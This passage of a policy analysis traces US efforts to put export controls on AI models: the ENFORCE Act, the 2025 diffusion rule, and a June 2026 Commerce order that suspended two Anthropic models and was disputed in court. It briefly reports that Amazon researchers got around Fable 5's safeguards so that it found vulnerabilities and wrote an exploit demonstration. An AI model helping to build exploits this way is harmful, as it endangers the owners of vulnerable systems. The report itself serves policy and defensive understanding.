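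Universities could have needed export licences even without sending anything abroad, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, known as a deemed export. The American Action Forum warned that universities "would have to" obtain licences for many of their foreign students. That was an overstatement, since the bill left the decision to the government, but the risk was real. The 2026 controls on Anthropic's models, which Commerce imposed by private letter, applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, according to Chris McGuire, speaking on ChinaTalk. The Forum also worried about early research, because the bill's definition covered models that merely resembled dangerous ones, and approval can involve several departments.

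Supporters mainly answered that BIS would have discretion, which the Foundation for American Innovation said would let it tailor controls to specific threats. City Journal added that BIS's critics usually call it lax, "not overzealous". It also argued that BIS had a reason for restraint, because Chinese companies' dependence on models like Llama let American companies set global standards.

This answers the claim that the bill would certainly have harmed American companies, but it is much less reassuring to a company deciding whether to spend heavily on a model that it might later need permission to sell. The 2026 letter to Anthropic also suggests that Commerce is not always lax. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes such restrictions, writes in *Model Panic* that two Anthropic models went offline worldwide for 18 days, which benefited Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight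 models. Commerce did this without the ENFORCE Act, so the episode is evidence of how officials use broad powers, not of the bill's effects.

The bill could have addressed SIIA's objections better by borrowing from existing law. ECRA's procedure for emerging technologies, set out in the U.S. Code, requires the government to invite public comment and to consider how controls would affect American development, what other countries are developing, and whether the controls would work. The introduced bill let BIS license covered AI systems without following that procedure.

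#### Whether a licence suits an AI model

SIIA also argued that licensing is unsuited to AI models because they are "constantly learning and adapting". This is mostly wrong, because a model's weights, including those in a copy sold to a customer, normally stay the same after training until someone changes them. Developers do release new versions often, so a licence for one version might not cover the next, but BIS has dealt with the same problem in other software.

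That includes encryption software, which SIIA said was different because it exists in "completed versions", though it gets updates too. A better comparison would have been how officials can tell what needs a licence. For encryption, the rules could refer to technical features such as key length. No single number shows whether an AI model can help someone make a nerve agent, so officials have to test it. SIIA separately pointed out that there were no agreed baselines for evaluating the risks in the bill. This was its best argument, and the supporters never really answered it.

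Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which Biden issued in October 2023, already required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training, security and safety tests. SIIA wanted that process to mature, with more money for the new US AI Safety Institute to evaluate models, before Congress considered going further.

It made sense to test models before licensing them, but reporting is not a substitute for an export control. Officials might have learned from a report that a model was dangerous and still had no clear power to stop its sale, which was the sponsors' complaint. The alternative was also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, eight months after SIIA recommended relying on it.

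#### Helping the open-source rivals

Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center raised a different objection when he spoke to Axios about the Biden administration's plans to restrict closed models. He argued that such controls would hurt companies like OpenAI and help open-source companies like Meta "leap ahead". He also doubted that anyone could track where the software went.

His point about tracking is strongest for weights that someone has already copied, since a file doesn't leave a trail the way a shipment of chips does. A licence requirement could still have stopped an American company from openly selling its weights to a Chinese one, because the seller would have had a lot to lose by breaking the law. The bill would have done much less to prevent theft or resale.

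His point about rivals is harder to answer, and McCaul's assurance strengthens it. If BIS had left open models unrestricted, a company could have supplied all of China by publishing its weights, but would have needed permission to sell unpublished weights to even one Chinese customer. Chinese developers already relied heavily on open models. In March 2024, Chinese state media quoted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research lab, as saying that most Chinese models were built on Llama, according to Reuters.

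If BIS had required licenses only for sales to China, it would probably not have hurt OpenAI much, since the company was already blocking access to its models there by late 2024. But the requirement would have improved American security only modestly while Meta kept giving away models nearly as good. To improve security more, BIS would have had to control open models, which the joint letter's signatories had told open-source developers not to fear.

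## Why did the bill not become law, and did the government need it?

The ENFORCE Act never got a vote on the House floor, and it expired with the 118th Congress on 3 January 2025. Ten days later BIS used powers it already had to put export controls on the weights of some AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models. So the government could act without the bill, though it is much less certain that it could have won in court without it.

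### After the committee vote

McCaul failed to attach the revised bill to the defence bill in June 2024. That September the House passed a companion bill, the Remote Access Security Act, but did not take up the ENFORCE Act. The American Institute of Physics tracks science legislation, and its *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act* lists no action on the bill after the committee vote of 22 May 2024.

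Neither the sponsors nor the House leadership seems to have explained why the bill did not become law. The committee approved it 43-3, so opposition there probably wasn't the obstacle. The dispute over open-source models may have made the bill look harder to pass than the remote access bill, which didn't raise that question. Commerce was also working on its own rule, so some members may have seen less need to hurry. Both explanations are guesses. McCaul, the bill's most powerful sponsor, then had to give up the committee chair in January 2025 because of Republican term limits, just when the bill needed to be reintroduced.

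The House passed the Remote Access Security Act again in January 2026, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), and it was still pending that June. The ENFORCE Act doesn't seem to have been reintroduced. When lawyers argued in June 2026 about whether Commerce could control AI models, they cited the Remote Access Security Act as the pending bill, although a new ENFORCE Act would have been more directly relevant. That isn't proof, since another bill could have included some of the ENFORCE Act's clauses.

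### The AI diffusion rule

A week before President Biden left office, BIS published a rule that mostly concerned chips but also restricted model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". BIS relied on ECRA. The formal citation of authority in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* also lists IEEPA and some older executive orders, but BIS did not change that citation, so it was not claiming any new power. Eight months before the rule, McCaul had said that BIS "lacks the clear legal authority" to control exports of AI systems, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*.

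The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Biden's 2023 executive order had used the same figure to decide which developers had to report to the government. Companies based in the United States and some allied countries could still send their own weights to many places, but not to countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says the rule also applied to certain weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology.

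A threshold like this is much easier to apply than the ENFORCE Act's definition, because a developer knows roughly how much computing it has used, but it is a cruder measure of danger. BIS's example of a dangerous system was a model trained on chemical or biological data that could help non-experts make weapons. Specialised biology models of the time used far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the rule would have missed them. The ENFORCE Act would have covered such a model if it was capable enough, though BIS would have had to test it to find out.

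The rule did not control open-weight models, or closed models less powerful than the best open ones, so it would have covered fewer closed models as open models improved. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the rule for leaving most open-source development outside the controls. The joint letter's signatories, who supported the bill, deserve some credit for predicting that BIS would do this.

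In *ARI Applauds New AI Export Control Framework*, Carson called the rule a big step forward but said there was "still work left to do" to "account for open AI models". He didn't say what that work was, but he had just compared advanced AI to missile blueprints, so he probably meant more restrictions. Only four months earlier, ARI had signed a letter telling open-source developers that their fears were unfounded.

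Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. Two days before that, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains. BIS may never have formally repealed the rule, since Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* still described it in June 2026 as one that the administration had a policy of not enforcing. No company ever needed a licence under the new entry, so none had much reason to sue.

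The rule is good evidence that BIS thought ECRA already covered closed weights, but it doesn't show that a court would have agreed. The government would still have had a decent argument. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control law, because they are the technology itself. BIS had also avoided the hardest legal questions, which concern published software and free speech, by leaving out open models.

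### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

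At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. This kind of letter is a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for something. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). This one required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

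The letter required a licence only for foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it cut off all users worldwide, including Americans.

Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions the letter cited. One is the section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an EAR rule that lets BIS require a licence when an item might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

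The controls ended by negotiation. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence because appropriate safeguards against diversion were now in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). According to a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Fable became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Commerce did not publish a general rule that other developers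 could follow.

The two sides never agreed on how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Under the ENFORCE Act, BIS could have claimed authority without winning that argument. The bill defined covered systems by a model's underlying abilities, regardless of its safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model, which is close to the bill's wording. Since Fable is the same model underneath, BIS could probably have treated both as covered systems from the day Anthropic released them.

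### Would the order have survived in court?

Some lawyers thought the government had a fairly strong legal case. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by an export lawyer, calls the government's case "persuasive", since export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible, though he wrote before the letter was public. Later, more detailed analyses were more sceptical.

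Their main doubt was whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. The weights never left Anthropic's servers. BIS had repeated its 2009 opinion on remote access in 2011 and 2014, and Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on BIS's website. Under the EAR, an export to a foreigner inside the United States requires a "release" of technology or source code, and someone typing questions into Fable sees neither the code nor the weights.

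Commerce could reply that distillation makes access nearly as good as a release, because a customer who makes enough queries can copy much of what a model does. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing this to ordinary software. The EAR's rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly work out the source code from it. The analogy is good but perhaps not decisive, because distillation has become a standard industrial technique, while reverse engineering is usually slow and incomplete.

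The order's breadth was another weakness. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to British and Canadian users. Mayer Brown says using this rule to justify a worldwide requirement was unprecedented.

Commerce may also have skipped the procedure for identifying emerging technologies in the ECRA section it cited, which includes public notice and consultation between departments. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed it, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He said is-informed letters don't go through the same process as licence applications. He may be right about the letters,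 but that doesn't obviously mean Commerce could skip the procedure in the ECRA section.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA. Legion also argued that Fable and its outputs were informational materials. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit, so the court had little time to rule on these claims and probably little left to decide. Anthropic, which had the most to lose, complied with the order and negotiated.

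An uncertain power can therefore be very effective, at least for a few weeks, because a company that ignores an export control letter risks criminal charges, and few would take that risk to test a legal theory. Officials seem to have noticed this. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). But a developer prepared to fight for a year might still win, and the government would then lose a power it had come to rely on.

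The ENFORCE Act would have fixed much of this. It would have let BIS control the model itself, without limiting the controls to particular countries. The introduced version would also have undercut Legion's argument about informational materials. BIS's authority over remote use would have remained less certain. The Remote Access Security Act covers remote access directly, but only to items that BIS already controls. Together the two bills would have given Commerce nearly all the authority it claimed in June 2026. McCaul was right that the government's authority was unclear, especially over access, but BIS already had some power to act.

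The bill would have done much less about the complaints people made in June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) proposed a new review agency with purpose-built emergency powers and safeguards against political or corporate influence. The ENFORCE Act included none of this, so it would have made the order easier to defend in court without making it fairer to Anthropic.

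### ARI's move towards chips

In June 2026, Carson objected to how Commerce had acted, but ARI did not say that Commerce lacked the authority to act. He wanted AI regulation to be consistent across the industry, and MacKenzie quotes his warning that such decisions need protection from "impulse and political favoritism".

That is in tension with the 2024 joint letter, which praised BIS's ability to judge AI systems case by case. A private letter to one company about two models is a clear example of case-by-case control. The two positions are compatible if officials judge each case by published criteria, but the bill ARI supported didn't require BIS to publish any criteria beyond a definition of covered systems.

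ARI had also regretted the end of the diffusion rule. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement* that in May 2025 Carson called the rule "an important step forward" because it kept both chips and powerful model weights from adversaries and their trading partners. In April, ARI had urged the Trump administration to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, and it applauded when the administration did so.

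By 2026, ARI was endorsing export control bills that dealt almost entirely with hardware:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China and other foreign competitors.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, to help detect smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would limit access to the specialised equipment that chipmakers need.
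- The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report chip smuggling to Commerce.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the last two, according to Rocco's *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports*. The first three were due to go into a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. Neither step made any of them law, and both chambers still had to agree on a final defence bill.

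ARI also backed the White House's request for another $215 million for BIS, nearly seven times the increase it had supported two years earlier. (It said that public opinion strongly supported this approach, but the poll results it cited were about lethal force and surveillance.)

ARI's emphasis moved from models to chips, though less sharply than the list suggests. It had supported chip controls since at least June 2024, and it had already left the ENFORCE Act off its list of priorities in November 2024. The change also followed President Trump's statement in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, which gave supporters of chip controls something urgent to oppose. By June 2026, the government had also used more power over models than ARI thought wise, so there was less reason to lobby for a bill granting such power.

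### Chinese models since 2024

SIIA had warned that licensing would help foreign competitors. Congress never passed the ENFORCE Act, and Chinese developers now make the best open-weight models. Because the United States lost its lead without any such licensing, SIIA's members can't blame export controls on models for the loss. Their warning could still be right, since Chinese developers might have pulled ahead sooner if BIS had also restricted American releases.

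A control on American models can also achieve less when Chinese models have similar capabilities. When Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI, was one that found them all and reproduced the exploit. BIS can't stop anyone in China from using that model.

A ban on exporting weights would not by itself stop distillation, in which a developer trains a rival model on another model's answers. US agencies complained about this practice in September 2026. Restricting access to models is a more direct remedy, and the Commerce Department tried it on two models in June 2026. But Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, let alone identify the few who might be collecting answers for distillation.
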